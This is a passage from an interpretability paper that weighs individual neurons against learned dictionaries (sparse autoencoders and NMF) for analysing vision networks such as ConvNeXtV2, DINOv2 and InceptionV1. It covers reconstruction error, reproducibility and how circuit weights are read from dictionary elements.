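Neurons have three practical advantages. They describe a layer exactly, they need no training, and their connections are the network's own weights.

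SAEs reduce accuracy very little in ConvNeXtV2 but usually more in DINOv2, so the importance of exact reconstruction depends on the network. Even when the average loss is small, an SAE may change the network's predictions on the few images that an analyst wants to explain. Neurons avoid this problem because together they capture the layer's full activation.

Because neurons need no further training, two analysts who study the same network work with the same units. With an SAE, they would have to choose the number of elements and the strength of a sparsity penalty, and a second training run often produces a different dictionary. Analysts can still give a neuron the wrong name, but anyone can check that name against the same neuron.

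Being able to read weights directly from the network matters most for studying circuits. The connection from one neuron to a later one is a single number for a 1×1 filter, or a small grid of numbers for a larger filter. For a dictionary element with direction d, one has to calculate the connection as d · w, where w contains the later neuron's weights. The class weights of NMF elements are calculated the same way.

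The calculation becomes harder when the next layer has a dictionary too. The first element's contribution then passes through the ReLU of every neuron in that layer, and through the second dictionary's encoder, before it affects an element of that dictionary. Whether it has any effect can depend on what else is in the image, so no single number describes the connection. Errors in both dictionaries add to the uncertainty.

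For a polysemantic neuron such as 4e:55, exact weights are less useful, because they do not show which of its meanings the network uses.

Whether learned features are better than neurons therefore depends partly on the neurons. InceptionV1's curve detectors are clear enough that an analyst can read their circuits from the weights, and a dictionary mainly adds orientations between the known ones. Learned directions are more useful for neurons with unclear meanings, and in deeper layers, where people found NMF elements easiest to recognize. An analyst can also use both together, since d · w gives readable weights from a dictionary element to any neuron in the next layer.
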